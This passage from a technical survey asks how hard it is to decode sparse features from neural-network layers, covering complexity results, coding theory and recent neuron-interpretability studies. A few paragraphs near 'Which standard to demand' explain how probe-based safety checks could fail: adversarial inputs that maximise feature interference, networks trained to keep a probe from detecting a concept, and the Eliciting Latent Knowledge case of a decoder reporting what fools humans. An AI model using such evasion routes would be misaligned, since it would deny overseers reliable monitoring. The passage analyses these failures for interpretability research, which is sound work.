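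Vompa made the opposite choice. The set of active features is fixed in advance, and the feature directions are then drawn at random. Each direction also serves as its own probe. The interference in one reading is a sum of up to k random overlaps, and the probability that it exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding this up over all m features and requiring a total of at most δ gives

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

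This is the width of order k log m that suffices for a typical input.

For k = 20, ε = 0.5, a million features and a failure rate of δ = 0.01, the first factor is 160 and the logarithm is about 19.1, so the layer needs about 3,060 neurons without noise. Setting aside a fifth of the error tolerance for noise raises this to about 4,780. The worst-case formula of Garg and colleagues, 4k² ln(m)/ε², gives about 88,400 neurons for the same features and tolerance.

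Most of this difference comes from the number of inputs that must work at once. A million features have about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of 20, and each active feature can be 1 or −1. If we also sum the failure probability over all these cases, Vompa's argument becomes a worst-case guarantee too.

| Requirement | Neurons |
|---|---|
| One given set of 20 features, failure rate 1 in 100 | 3,060 |
| One given set of 20 features, failure rate 1 in a million | 4,530 |
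| All sets of 20 features, failure rate 1 in 100 | 42,700 |
| All sets of 20 features, formula of Garg and colleagues | 88,400 |

Making failures 10,000 times rarer requires less than 50% more neurons. Ruling them out for every set requires about 14 times as many neurons, because the logarithm of the number of sets grows with k, so the factor of k in the required number of neurons becomes k².

Vompa also simulated the decoder in layers of 64 to 512 neurons with up to 4,096 features, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. When failures were rare, a bell-curve approximation of the interference closely predicted their frequency. The formula above is slightly more conservative than that approximation.

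The 1 per cent failure rate is measured over random dictionaries, so a given network may fail on a different share of inputs. If the inputs are chosen without regard to the dictionary, at least 90 per cent of random dictionaries fail on at most 10 per cent of the inputs, since otherwise the overall failure rate would exceed 1 per cent.

Training breaks this condition because it fits the dictionary to the inputs. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. Their interference then usually helps, since each feature makes the other read more strongly when both are present. The same interference causes errors on unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". A trained dictionary may therefore do better than a random one on common inputs and worse on rare ones.

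### Random supports and badly conditioned dictionaries

Both of these results need directions with little overlap. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos, 2025) proved that a random support can make decoding fast for any dictionary, even one in which all feature directions are nearly parallel. The support is a uniformly random set of k features, and an adversary can choose their values as long as the activations stay within a fixed size.

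Nearly parallel directions are a problem for basis pursuit because huge feature values with opposite signs can cancel to give ordinary activations. The algorithm first rewrites the dictionary in a different basis. For most supports, large values then appear only in a small set of coordinates identified in advance, and the absolute values of the other coordinates have a small sum. The algorithm fits the identified coordinates without a penalty and penalises the rest.

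The guarantee applies to prediction error, the mean squared difference between the noiseless activations and those that the decoder's feature values would produce. A small prediction error doesn't mean the feature values are right. If "cat" and "tiger" had the same direction, a decoder could report one instead of the other with no prediction error.

The theorem also requires a large width, which grows with k⁴ log m. For 20 active features out of a million, that is more than two neurons per feature, before any constants. For realistic sizes the theorem therefore requires at least as many neurons as features, and it is mainly of interest because it narrows down which instances could be hard. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any proof that sparse decoding is hard must use supports that depend on the dictionary. The exact-cover instances do this, since their active features are the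 ones that form a cover.

The average-case algorithm may fail on a share δ of supports, and its running time grows with a power of 1/δ. There are fewer than mᵏ supports, so with δ = 1/mᵏ the algorithm could not fail on any of them and would solve the worst case. If the running time grew much more slowly with 1/δ, this setting would give a faster worst-case algorithm than Chandrasekaran and colleagues believe is possible.

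### Answers that are determined but slow to find

Some problems seem to be hard even for random instances. A statistical-computational gap is a range of conditions in which the data determine the answer but no known fast algorithm finds it. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, illustrates this with the planted clique problem. Among n people, a coin toss determines whether each pair are friends. Then a group is chosen at random, and all its members are made friends with each other. The task is to find the group.

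The largest group of mutual friends that arises by chance has about 2 log₂ n members, or about 40 for a million people. A search through small groups will find a planted group noticeably larger than this, but it takes time n^O(log n), which is more than polynomial. The known polynomial-time methods need a planted group of around √n members, or 1,000 for a million people. Decades of work have produced no fast way to find planted groups between these two sizes.

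NP-hardness doesn't explain this gap. Finding the largest group of mutual friends in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, yet a planted group of several thousand among a million people is easy to find. Wein notes that nobody currently has the tools to derive the hardness of such random problems from P ≠ NP.

Basis pursuit leaves hardly any gap for sparse features in a random dictionary with independent entries, but a small change to the code can create one. In mixed sparse regression, each measurement comes from one of two hidden sparse lists, with no label to show which. In a special case, the two lists differ only in sign, which is like reading a layer where the sign of each neuron's activation is randomly flipped. *Statistical-Computational Tradeoffs in Mixed Sparse Linear Regression* (2023) gives evidence of a gap in this case even without noise. The best methods it reports need on the order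 of k² log m measurements.

Correlations between feature directions can have a similar effect. *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes concurrent work on dictionaries drawn from a bell curve, in which fast decoders need roughly k² neurons and slow ones roughly k. That result assumes a matching gap between fast and slow algorithms for sparse PCA, the problem of finding a single sparse direction along which data vary unusually strongly. The extra factor of k matters, but it is far less severe than the exponential difficulty of the cryptographic examples.

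### Evidence from low-degree polynomials

Nobody can prove that such gaps are real, so researchers prove that large classes of algorithms fail. One popular class is low-degree polynomials. In the planted clique problem, the input has one variable for each pair of people, equal to 1 if they are friends. The number of friendships is a polynomial of degree 1 in these variables, and the number of groups of three mutual friends is a polynomial of degree 3. An algorithm can compute such a polynomial and report a planted group if the result is unusually high.

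How well this can work depends on the polynomial's advantage,

(average with a planted group − average without) / (standard deviation without)

The number of friendships among a million people has a standard deviation of about 354,000. A planted group of 3,000 adds about 2.25 million friendships, more than six standard deviations, which is easy to notice. A group of 1,000 adds about 250,000, or 0.7 standard deviations, and a group of 40 adds only 390, which is too few to notice.

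If the group is smaller than n^c for some fixed c below ½, no polynomial of degree up to nearly (log n)² can reliably tell the two cases apart. Degree log n is usually taken to represent polynomial time, because polynomials of about that degree can approximate many of the best fast algorithms, including common ones based on eigenvalues. Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that this correspondence holds for random problems with enough symmetry and some noise. If he is right, a bounded advantage at slightly more than logarithmic degree would rule out every polynomial-time test.

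The conjecture required noise because researchers already knew of a counterexample without it. The problem is to decide whether a list of linear equations modulo 2 was constructed to have a common solution or chosen entirely at random. Low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the two cases, but Gaussian elimination, the school method of solving equations by substitution, does so quickly. Gaussian elimination fails, however, if even a few of the equations are wrong.

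The conjecture has since proved false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a stronger version for longer running times, using an algorithm that decodes error-correcting codes. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao constructed random networks in which any set of up to roughly (log n)² links behaves exactly like independent coin tosses, so all polynomials up to that degree have an advantage of zero. Yet a test can distinguish these networks from truly random ones in time proportional to n², even after coin tosses replace a small fixed share of the links.

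Mao's construction gives each point in the network a hidden label and computes the links from the labels with low-degree polynomials modulo 2. The test takes part of the table of links and multiplies small groups of its entries to form a larger table. The polynomial structure keeps the rank of this larger table low, whereas random links almost always give it the maximum rank. Noise corrupts some columns, but enough remain unaffected to keep the rank below the maximum.

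No low-degree statistic can distinguish Mao's networks from coin tosses, yet a fast algorithm can detect structure in them. This bears on the idea that an efficient code must be hard to read because its activations look like coin tosses. Detecting structure is easier than decoding it, so the example doesn't supply a decoder. But a failed search for clusters and correlations is weaker evidence of hardness than it may seem.

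Other kinds of evidence have similar limits. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes the statistical query model, in which an algorithm receives only noisy averages over the data. For one problem about finding a hidden pattern in a four-dimensional array with side length p, such algorithms need at least p³ samples, while ordinary eigenvalue methods need only about p². A lower bound for a restricted class of algorithms can therefore greatly overstate how many samples algorithms outside that class need.

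Buhai and colleagues still consider a vanishing advantage possible evidence of hardness. Neither refutation gives a faster way to find planted cliques, and both use codes built for the refutation. For an unfamiliar code, however, a low-degree bound now also needs an argument that the code has no hidden algebraic structure of this sort.

### From hard lattices to hard dictionaries

Lattice problems provide evidence against all fast algorithms at once. This evidence relies on learning with errors, a random problem that Regev introduced in 2005. Someone chooses a secret list of numbers modulo q and publishes many random equations about it, each with a small error. For example, let q = 17 and let the secret be (3, 5). The equation 2s₁ + 7s₂ should give 41, which is 7 modulo 17, but with an error of 1 it gives 8. The equation 4s₁ + s₂ should give 0, but with an error of −1 it gives 16. Solving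 these two equations gives (4, 0) instead of (3, 5). With hundreds of unknowns, elimination combines so many equations that their errors add up and hide the answer.

Regev proved that a fast algorithm for random instances of this problem would yield a fast quantum algorithm for certain approximation problems on every lattice. His worst-case to average-case reduction samples random points of the given lattice and adds so much noise to them that the resulting equations look the same for any lattice. The random problem is therefore hard if the approximation problems are hard on even a few lattices. This is a stronger result than the one for discrete logarithms, which shows that random exponents are as hard as the worst ones for a given prime but doesn't relate the difficulty of different primes. No such reduction is known for NP-hard problems.

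Gupte and colleagues showed that this hardness extends to sparse decoding. They started from binary bounded distance decoding, a problem whose input is a list of r lattice directions and a target point. The target is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by +1 or −1, plus a small error. The task is to find the signs.

The obvious method, due to Babai, is to solve for the coefficients as if there were no error and then round them. It fails when the directions are nearly parallel. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) with signs + and − add up to (0.1, −0.1). An error of 0.12 in the second coordinate moves the target to (0.1, 0.02). Solving for the coefficients then gives −0.08 and 0.2, and rounding each to the nearer of 1 and −1 gets both signs wrong. The correct signs still give the point closest to the target, so they can be recovered in principle.

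The reduction turns signs into sparse features by dividing the r signs into k blocks and creating one feature for every pattern of signs within a block. With 60 signs and 5 blocks, each block has 12 signs and 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, which makes 20,480 features. Exactly one feature in each block is active, so finding the 5 active features means finding all 60 signs. The layer needs at least 17 × 60 = 1,020 neurons. Five of them enforce the rule of one active feature per block, and each of the others measures a random combination of the lattice coordinates.

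Gupte and colleagues compare decoders of such a layer with the Lasso, a version of basis pursuit that tolerates noise. The Lasso's guaranteed error grows as the dictionary becomes more ill-conditioned, meaning that some sparse or nearly sparse combinations of features hardly affect the activations. The best possible error doesn't depend on the dictionary's conditioning. They prove that a fast decoder that improved sufficiently on the Lasso's guarantee would also improve on Babai's rounding for the corresponding lattice. Combined with Regev's result, this gives a distribution of decoding instances that are hard on average if lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

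The dictionaries in this distribution are singular, meaning that some nearly sparse combinations of features have no effect on the activations. Basis pursuit is therefore not guaranteed to recover the correct 5 features, although they are still the only sparse explanation. In the example, the 20,480 feature directions all lie in a space of at most 65 dimensions, even though the layer has 1,020 neurons. Gupte and colleagues list finding a hard distribution with better-behaved dictionaries as an open problem.

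Finding any good sparse explanation is also hard for nearly independent random directions, the best case for basis pursuit, if the layer has fewer than about k log m neurons. At that width many sparse explanations fit the activations, so finding one would not show that it was the right one. This result does not rule out reading features that the activations determine.

The lattice result is compatible with the theorem that random supports are easy for any dictionary. Its hard instances always have exactly one active feature per block, while a uniformly random support usually doesn't. With 20 blocks, fewer than one random support in 40 million has this form. The hard instances also require an error close to the noise level, which the easy algorithm doesn't guarantee when the noise is very small. A trained layer would resemble the hard instances if its features came in large groups of mutually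 exclusive alternatives, such as the possible words at one position, and if their directions were confined to a small part of the space. The first condition is quite natural. Researchers can measure the second, which would make the features hard for the network's own linear readouts to separate.

### Trained networks

Training does not produce any of these distributions, and Marshall and Kirchner wrote in 2024 that the average-case hardness of decoding is unknown for the one it does produce. A theorem about that distribution would have to specify the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and then describe the resulting dictionaries. Nobody can yet write the distribution down, so random and lattice dictionaries are used as substitutes. Maleki and colleagues describe the same problem across the whole field, where most results on statistical-computational gaps assume simple models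 with independent data, and how such gaps appear in deep learning is still an open question.

*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) studies how hard it is to find two different settings of a network's weights that give the same labels for the same random examples. Methods from statistical physics suggest that this is hard in typical cases, and message-passing algorithms failed well before the predicted limit. These results are evidence that hardness can appear in large networks without anyone encoding a hard problem in them. But a decoder has to recover something from the activations of one input, and the hardness of finding matching weights doesn't imply that decoding is hard.

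A linear probe checks whether a weighted sum of activations exceeds a threshold, a type of yes-or-no rule called a halfspace. If a concept is present exactly when several such rules are all satisfied, a small two-layer network can compute it, so a fast decoder exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that finding a good decoder from labelled examples is still hard for some of these concepts, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. This holds even if the learner may return any fast predictor, not just a combination of halfspaces.

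The result depends on being able to choose how the examples are distributed. For a layer, this means it covers activation vectors distributed in whatever way makes learning hardest. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that the result therefore doesn't rule out learning practical networks. Real data may have structure that the cryptographic examples lack, such as smoothness, a small number of relevant directions, or complex features built from simpler ones. Activations may have such structure too, but this is a conjecture about trained networks.

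### Which standard to demand

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center adopt a worst-case standard in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. Its designers want to know whether the diamond is really there, even if a thief has tampered with the cameras. They could train a decoder on cases where people can check the answer. But two kinds of decoder would be right in all of those cases and differ only when people are deceived. One reports what the network has computed about the diamond, and the other reports what a person would conclude from the footage.

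A high average score on labelled examples can't distinguish these decoders, however many examples there are. Christiano and colleagues therefore reject a method if someone can describe a plausible situation in which it would fail. They don't require evidence that the situation is common, because the cases that matter most may be rare and may arise only in systems more capable than any available for testing.

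The main reply to worst-case hardness results is that training doesn't select codes for being hard to decode. The hard instances in an NP-hardness proof are constructed to encode a hard problem, and there is no evident reason to expect gradient descent to produce them. If one-way functions exist, some networks can hide their inputs completely, so no method could decode every possible network quickly. Requiring a method to do so would therefore rule out all methods equally and wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

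This reply is much stronger for networks than for inputs. Even if training doesn't select for hard codes, people may look for hard inputs. With the decoder of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, an attacker who knows the dictionary can quickly work out which combination of features would interfere most with a given reading. The attacker then only has to find an input that activates those features. Random supports would contain such a combination extremely rarely, so the average-case theorem offers no protection. Even without an attacker, a decoder that is wrong on one input in 10,000 makes 100,000 errors on a billion inputs, and these may be concentrated on the unusual inputs that a safety check is meant to catch.

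The reply also assumes that nobody trains the network against the decoder, as Li and colleagues did with a training penalty to protect private data. If developers trained a network to keep a probe from detecting some concept, they would select for codes that the probe decodes poorly. An average over networks trained without this pressure wouldn't apply to that network.

For a single network with a known dictionary, researchers can sometimes prove a worst-case guarantee instead of relying on an average-case one. The sorting test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues gives the exact maximum number of active features for which their decoder works on every input. For a million features in 4,096 neurons, computing all the overlaps between features takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, a modest amount of computation for a modern graphics chip. The test covers only features that are either on or off, and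 it assumes that the activations contain nothing besides the features in the dictionary.

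## Whether optimal codes are hard to read, and whether networks learn them

Marshall and Kirchner's conjecture doesn't depend on anyone deliberately hiding a concept. If codes become less readable as they approach the information limit, any training that makes a network use its neurons efficiently would also make its layers harder to decode. This matters in practice only if optimal codes are hard to decode in general and training produces nearly optimal codes.

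### Why a good code looks like noise

The limit depends on whether there is noise. Without noise, an optimal code removes all redundancy, like a perfect compression program. With noise, it keeps just enough redundancy for the receiver to correct the errors. The most information that can get through a noisy channel reliably is the channel's capacity. For example, if a channel adds bell-curve noise with a variance of 1 to numbers whose average square is S, its capacity is

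½ log₂(1 + S)

bits per number, or 2 bits for S = 15.

Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that random codes can get as close to capacity as desired. The sender draws a separate list of numbers from a bell curve for each possible message, and the receiver looks for the list closest to the one that arrived. In *Optimal Coding in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Weichwald, Fomina and colleagues (2016) proved that as the lists get longer, any few of the received numbers look more and more like independent bell-curve noise with a variance of S + 1 to someone who watches the channel over many messages. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the number sent in a given position comes from one of an enormous collection of random lists, and pooling those lists gives back the original bell curve.

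Shannon remarked that signals should resemble white noise to approach the maximum rate. If one number in a signal helps predict another, the two carry some of the same information, which usually wastes capacity. But Weichwald and colleagues point out that a layer with correlated neurons can still carry more information than one without correlations, if its individual neurons vary more. Correlations alone therefore don't prove that a code is suboptimal.

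Random codes are slow to decode because they have no structure that would save the receiver from checking every possible message. At 1.9 bits per number, a list of 100 numbers can encode any of 2¹⁹⁰ messages. However, this does not show that every code near the limit is hard to read.

### Codes near the limit with fast decoders

Engineers took several decades to find codes that were both efficient and quick to decode. Two kinds of such codes are easiest to explain for the erasure channel, in which each bit either arrives intact or disappears. If a fraction ε of the bits disappears, the channel's capacity is 1 − ε message bits per transmitted bit.

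Low-density parity-check codes, which Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s, use parity checks that each involve only a few bits. Suppose a codeword has six bits, and bits 1, 2 and 3, bits 3, 4 and 5, and bits 5, 6 and 1 must each contain an even number of ones. The receiver gets 1 ? ? 0 1 ?, with three bits missing. The second check is missing only bit 3, which must be 1. The first check is then missing only bit 2, which must be 0, and the third gives 0 for bit 6. Each step uses one short check, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the codeword. With well-chosen checks, these codes can get as close to the capacity of the erasure channel as desired. They also do well against bell-curve noise. In 2001, Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed one that came within 0.04 decibels of the Shannon limit in simulations, a difference of less than 1 per cent in signal power.

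Polar codes, which Erdal Arıkan introduced in the late 2000s, provably reach capacity on a wide class of channels. The sender combines two bits u₁ and u₂ and transmits u₁ + u₂ (modulo 2) and u₂. Suppose half of all transmitted bits disappear. The receiver needs both transmitted bits to work out u₁, so it loses u₁ 75 per cent of the time. Once it knows u₁, either transmitted bit is enough to find u₂, so it loses u₂ only 25 per cent of the time. Combining the results in the same way again makes the good bits better and the bad bits worse:

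| Rounds | Bits | Chance of losing each bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 75%, 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 94%, 56%, 44%, 6% |
| 3 | 8 | 99.6%, 88%, 81%, 68%, 32%, 19%, 12%, 0.4% |

The average chance that a bit survives stays at 50 per cent, but after many rounds almost half of the bits are nearly certain to survive and almost half are nearly certain to disappear. The sender puts the message in the reliable bits and sets the others to 0, so the code carries about half a bit of the message per transmitted bit, which is the channel's capacity. Decoding n transmitted bits takes about n log₂ n steps, or roughly 10,000 for 1,024 bits.

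An optimal code for sparse features can also be quick to decode when there is no noise. Suppose exactly two of five features, numbered 0 to 4, are active at a time, and the layer stores only the pair's number in a fixed list of the ten possible pairs, written in binary. If the active features are a and b, with a less than b, this number is b(b − 1)/2 + a. A decoder given 7 finds the largest b for which b(b − 1)/2 is at most 7. That b is 4, which gives 6, so a is 7 − 6 = 1. The same method works for 1,000 features of which 50 are active. There are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets, so the number takes 283 bits, and no code can use fewer if the sets are equally likely. Decoding takes about 1,000 comparisons.

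A linear probe can't read this code. Feature 0 is active when the layer contains 0001 or 0110, and inactive when it contains 0010 or 0101. Both pairs of activation vectors have the same average, (0, ½, ½, ½), so no weighted sum can be above a threshold for the first pair and below it for the second. A researcher who tried only linear probes might conclude that feature 0 is hidden, although a short program would recover it.

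Optimality alone therefore doesn't make a code hard to decode. An optimal code can be hard, as the discrete exponential shows, but these examples are easy for anyone who knows the code. (Codes that are easy only for someone with a secret key are a separate matter.) The conjecture could still hold for the codes that training finds, though Marshall and Kirchner themselves give a reason to doubt this. They cite low-density parity-check codes as evidence that linear codes can perform about as well as nonlinear ones, so pressure towards efficiency doesn't necessarily push networks away from linear codes.

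### How close trained networks come to the limit

The most direct evidence that networks learn near-optimal codes is the fit between Marshall and Kirchner's compression rate and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. But those networks are also evidence against the conjecture. Each reconstructed its inputs from the compressed layer with one weighted sum per feature, a bias and a ReLU, so the layer could be read in a single step, with some error, even though it had close to the optimal number of neurons per feature. However, the comparison measures how many features a network represents, not how many bits a decoder can recover, so the codes may have been further from the limit than the fit suggests.

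Weichwald and colleagues looked for signs of optimal coding in a much larger network, a 16-layer image classifier from the VGG team. If a code is tuned to one mix of images, its neurons should be more correlated on other mixes. They measured the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer, first on 5,000 images in the class proportions of the training set and then on 1,000 random mixes of the classes. All but 33 of the random mixes raised more correlations than they lowered in layer 14, and all but 7 did in layer 15.

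This result fits optimal coding and shows that the code is tuned to its inputs, but it doesn't measure how close the code is to the limit. The random mixes were also more uneven than the training set, which has similar numbers of images in most classes. This unevenness could raise correlations even in a layer with an inefficient code.

Marshall and Kirchner measured redundancy through the variances of the activations. They used principal component analysis, which rotates the activation vectors so that the first coordinate has the largest possible variance, the second has the largest possible share of what remains, and so on. A very redundant code has nearly all its variance in a few coordinates, while a code without redundancy spreads it more evenly. Most layers lie in between, with the i-th variance roughly proportional to i^α for some negative α. At α = −1, the 100th variance is 1 per cent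 of the first, and at α = −0.5 it is 10 per cent.

| System | Exponent α |
|---|---|
| Image autoencoder, early layers | just below −1 |
| Image autoencoder, middle layers | above −1 |
| Image autoencoder, final layers | −1 or lower |
| GPT-2 XL, all layers | above −1 |
| Visual cortex of mice and macaques | below −1 |
| Zebrafish brain | about −0.7 |

The autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs images, had the least redundant codes in its middle layers, and none of its layers was close to either extreme. The exponents are rough because the fit used only coordinates 10 to 50 and the later layers departed strongly from a power law. The paper gives the training data as ImageNet in one place and as CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images, in another.

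The exponent gives an estimate of wasted capacity. A coordinate with a small variance uses only part of the available range of values, so it carries fewer bits. Marshall and Kirchner put the loss in a layer of d neurons at about

|α| × d × log₂(d/e)

bits, where e is about 2.718. For 1,000 neurons with 16 bits each and α = −1, that is about 8,500 of the 16,000 bits. This seems to be twice what it should be. The range that a coordinate covers is proportional to its standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, but the derivation uses the variance itself. With the standard deviation, the loss is about 4,300 bits. The layer would still be well below its capacity.

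### Noise, redundancy and GPT-2 XL

A network benefits from redundancy when its activations are noisy. Dropout, a common training method, sets a random share D of a layer's neurons to zero at each training step, so the layer acts as an erasure channel. After N such layers, a code with no redundancy would keep only a share (1 − D)ᴺ of its information, whereas an error-correcting code can keep a share of 1 − D. With 20 per cent dropout and ten layers, these shares are 11 and 80 per cent.

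Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout and found that the information did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. The network had therefore learned some form of error correction. In the image autoencoder, more dropout generally made the variances fall off faster. It also gave the later layers a step-like spectrum, which is typical of error-correcting codes, although the steps were less sharp than in a purely linear autoencoder.

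More dropout also made the autoencoder easier to read in one respect, because random weighted sums of its activations explained more of the variation in the input images. The more redundant codes were therefore more readable, as the conjecture predicts. But dropout could have increased redundancy and readability separately. It penalises a network for relying on any single neuron, which might by itself spread information about the image over many random sums.

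Marshall and Kirchner compared single neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL with random weighted sums of a layer's neurons. GPT-4 described the texts that activated each neuron or sum, and another model used the description to predict activations on new text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Single neurons scored relatively well in the first layers, worse up to about two-thirds of the way through the network, and better again towards the end. Random sums showed the opposite pattern. A layer that is hard to read neuron by neuron may therefore be easier to read through weighted sums of its neurons. The experiment doesn't establish that layers with less redundancy are harder to read overall.

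### What a variance spectrum can't show

A variance spectrum shows how evenly a layer spreads its activity over different directions, but not how hard that activity is to decode. If 1,000 neurons store independent coin tosses as 1 or −1, the tosses can be read directly and all 1,000 variances are equal. Encrypting the tosses leaves the spectrum just as flat but makes them unreadable without the key. A steep spectrum doesn't guarantee readability either, since storing three copies of every encrypted bit would leave two-thirds of the variances at zero without making the bits easier to decode.

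The spectrum also misses some redundancy. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are independent, each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and neuron 3 is their product. No two neurons are correlated, so the spectrum is flat and the layer appears to hold three bits. But it holds only two, because any two neurons determine the third. A flat spectrum is therefore weak evidence that a code is close to optimal.

### Single neurons in 2026

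Marshall and Kirchner expected only a small fraction of neurons to be free of unrelated meanings. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks have one main job. The evidence includes preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B that treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90 per cent had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

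Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, an early image classifier that supplied some of the original evidence for superposition. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron was responding to a V shape they share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after some changes to the architecture, with the same network size and training data. The pressure to save neurons should have been about the same in both versions, so the comparison is evidence that something other than efficient packing made the original hard to read.

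*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), studied a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many groups of neurons for each token, or piece of text. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in these groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a description of a single neuron, a second model could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts 95 per cent of the time.

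If a neuron matters for only 7.8 per cent of tokens, its code is far from optimal. The formula behind the compression rate implies that a neuron holding a 16-bit value on those tokens and nothing on the rest would carry at most about 1.6 bits per token, a tenth of its capacity. This estimate ignores any information in the weak activations, which barely affect the model's predictions but might still be readable by a decoder.

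In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both when the text is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron's output is the same. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Earlier that year, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with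 individual neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

Tigges and colleagues' findings on sparsity come from one model, and a wider comparison is less encouraging. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit, a 2.9 per cent rise in error, to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 (under 800 per layer) to about 286,000 (about 4,600 per layer). The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-mixture models. Larger models may therefore have more features active at once, which would make them harder to read linearly at a given width.

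Other researchers doubt that the new evidence changes much. *Media Monitor* cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata also warns that the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

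Concepts represented by readable neurons are easy to decode, because reading a neuron takes almost no computation. But even a high share of readable neurons can't rule out hidden concepts elsewhere. If 2 per cent of the neurons in a million-neuron model were unreadable, there would be 20,000 neurons that nobody understands. These studies also concern the wide hidden layers inside the model's blocks. The activation vectors that pass between blocks have fewer numbers, so features there may overlap more.

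### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

A trained network can hide information in a cryptographic code only if gradient descent can find such a code. Gradient descent often fails to learn even parity, a simple function that indicates whether some unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of ones. If the subset has three bits and the network has found only two of them, its guesses on random inputs are right exactly half the time. Finding some of the bits therefore doesn't improve accuracy, so training has no slope to follow.

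Lower bounds in the statistical query model, where an algorithm sees only noisy averages over the data, make this precise. Different parities, written as functions with values 1 and −1, are uncorrelated with each other. So if a function's average square is at most 1, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities of n bits sum to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with it. For 100 bits and an error of τ = 0.001, one noisy average may rule out no more than a million of the roughly 10³⁰ parities, so the algorithm may need about 10²⁴ averages.

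Gradient descent learns from averages of this kind. If η is the network's output, f is the target and the loss is the squared error, the gradient for a weight w is the average of

2(η − f) × ∂η/∂w

over the data. Only the term with f depends on the unknown subset, and it is a correlation between the target and a function that the network already determines. Gaussian elimination can find the subset quickly from examples without errors, so the data do contain the answer. The bounds don't strictly cover training on individual examples with exact arithmetic, but they explain why the signal in ordinary training is so weak.

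Arithmetic with remainders has the same problem. In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) studied multiplication by an unknown number a modulo a prime p. They measured how much the gradient varies with a, because a gradient that barely varies carries little information about a. They proved that this variance shrinks roughly like 1/√p or faster, and their experiments suggested 1/p. An algorithm that uses approximate gradients needs more than about p^(1/6) steps to distinguish values of a, or about 2³⁴¹ steps for a 2,048-bit prime. In their tests, networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer became less likely to learn even the last bit of the product as p grew.

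Yet multiplication modulo p is easy to undo for anyone who knows a, so a function can be hard to learn by gradient descent but easy to decode. The bound also doesn't directly cover the discrete exponential, because p, g and x are all inputs and there is no secret to learn. A network that started with the right weights would need no training. A network learning gˣ mod p from an ordinary random start probably gets just as little partial credit, but the bound for multiplication doesn't prove this.

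### Experiments on modular exponentiation

In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained small four-layer transformers to compute aᵇ mod c, with a and b up to a million but c only up to 100. Test accuracy was 13 per cent when all values of a and b were equally likely in the training examples, and about 80 per cent when small values were more common.

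The best network needed 3,000 rounds of training with 300,000 examples each, or 900 million examples in total. For a given modulus c, the answer depends only on the remainder when a is divided by c and on where b falls in a sequence of at most c steps before it repeats. All moduli up to 100 together therefore have fewer than 340,000 essentially different cases, so the network could in principle have learned much of the task as a large lookup table.

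There are signs that the network learned more than that. Between rounds 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped from about 20 to 100 per cent. All four are multiples of 23, so the network had probably learned something they share. But when Africa and colleagues examined how it represented numbers, they found no clear grouping by parity, prime factors or similar properties.

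Results for simpler operations are mixed. In *Machine learning for modular multiplication* (2024), networks trained with primes such as 83 and 179 mostly got 0 per cent of unseen inputs right. *SALSA* (2022) reports high accuracy on modular multiplication for moduli of up to 22 bits, but training required between 10q and 50q examples for a modulus q. A fixed multiplier has only q possible inputs, so the training data contained more examples than possible inputs.

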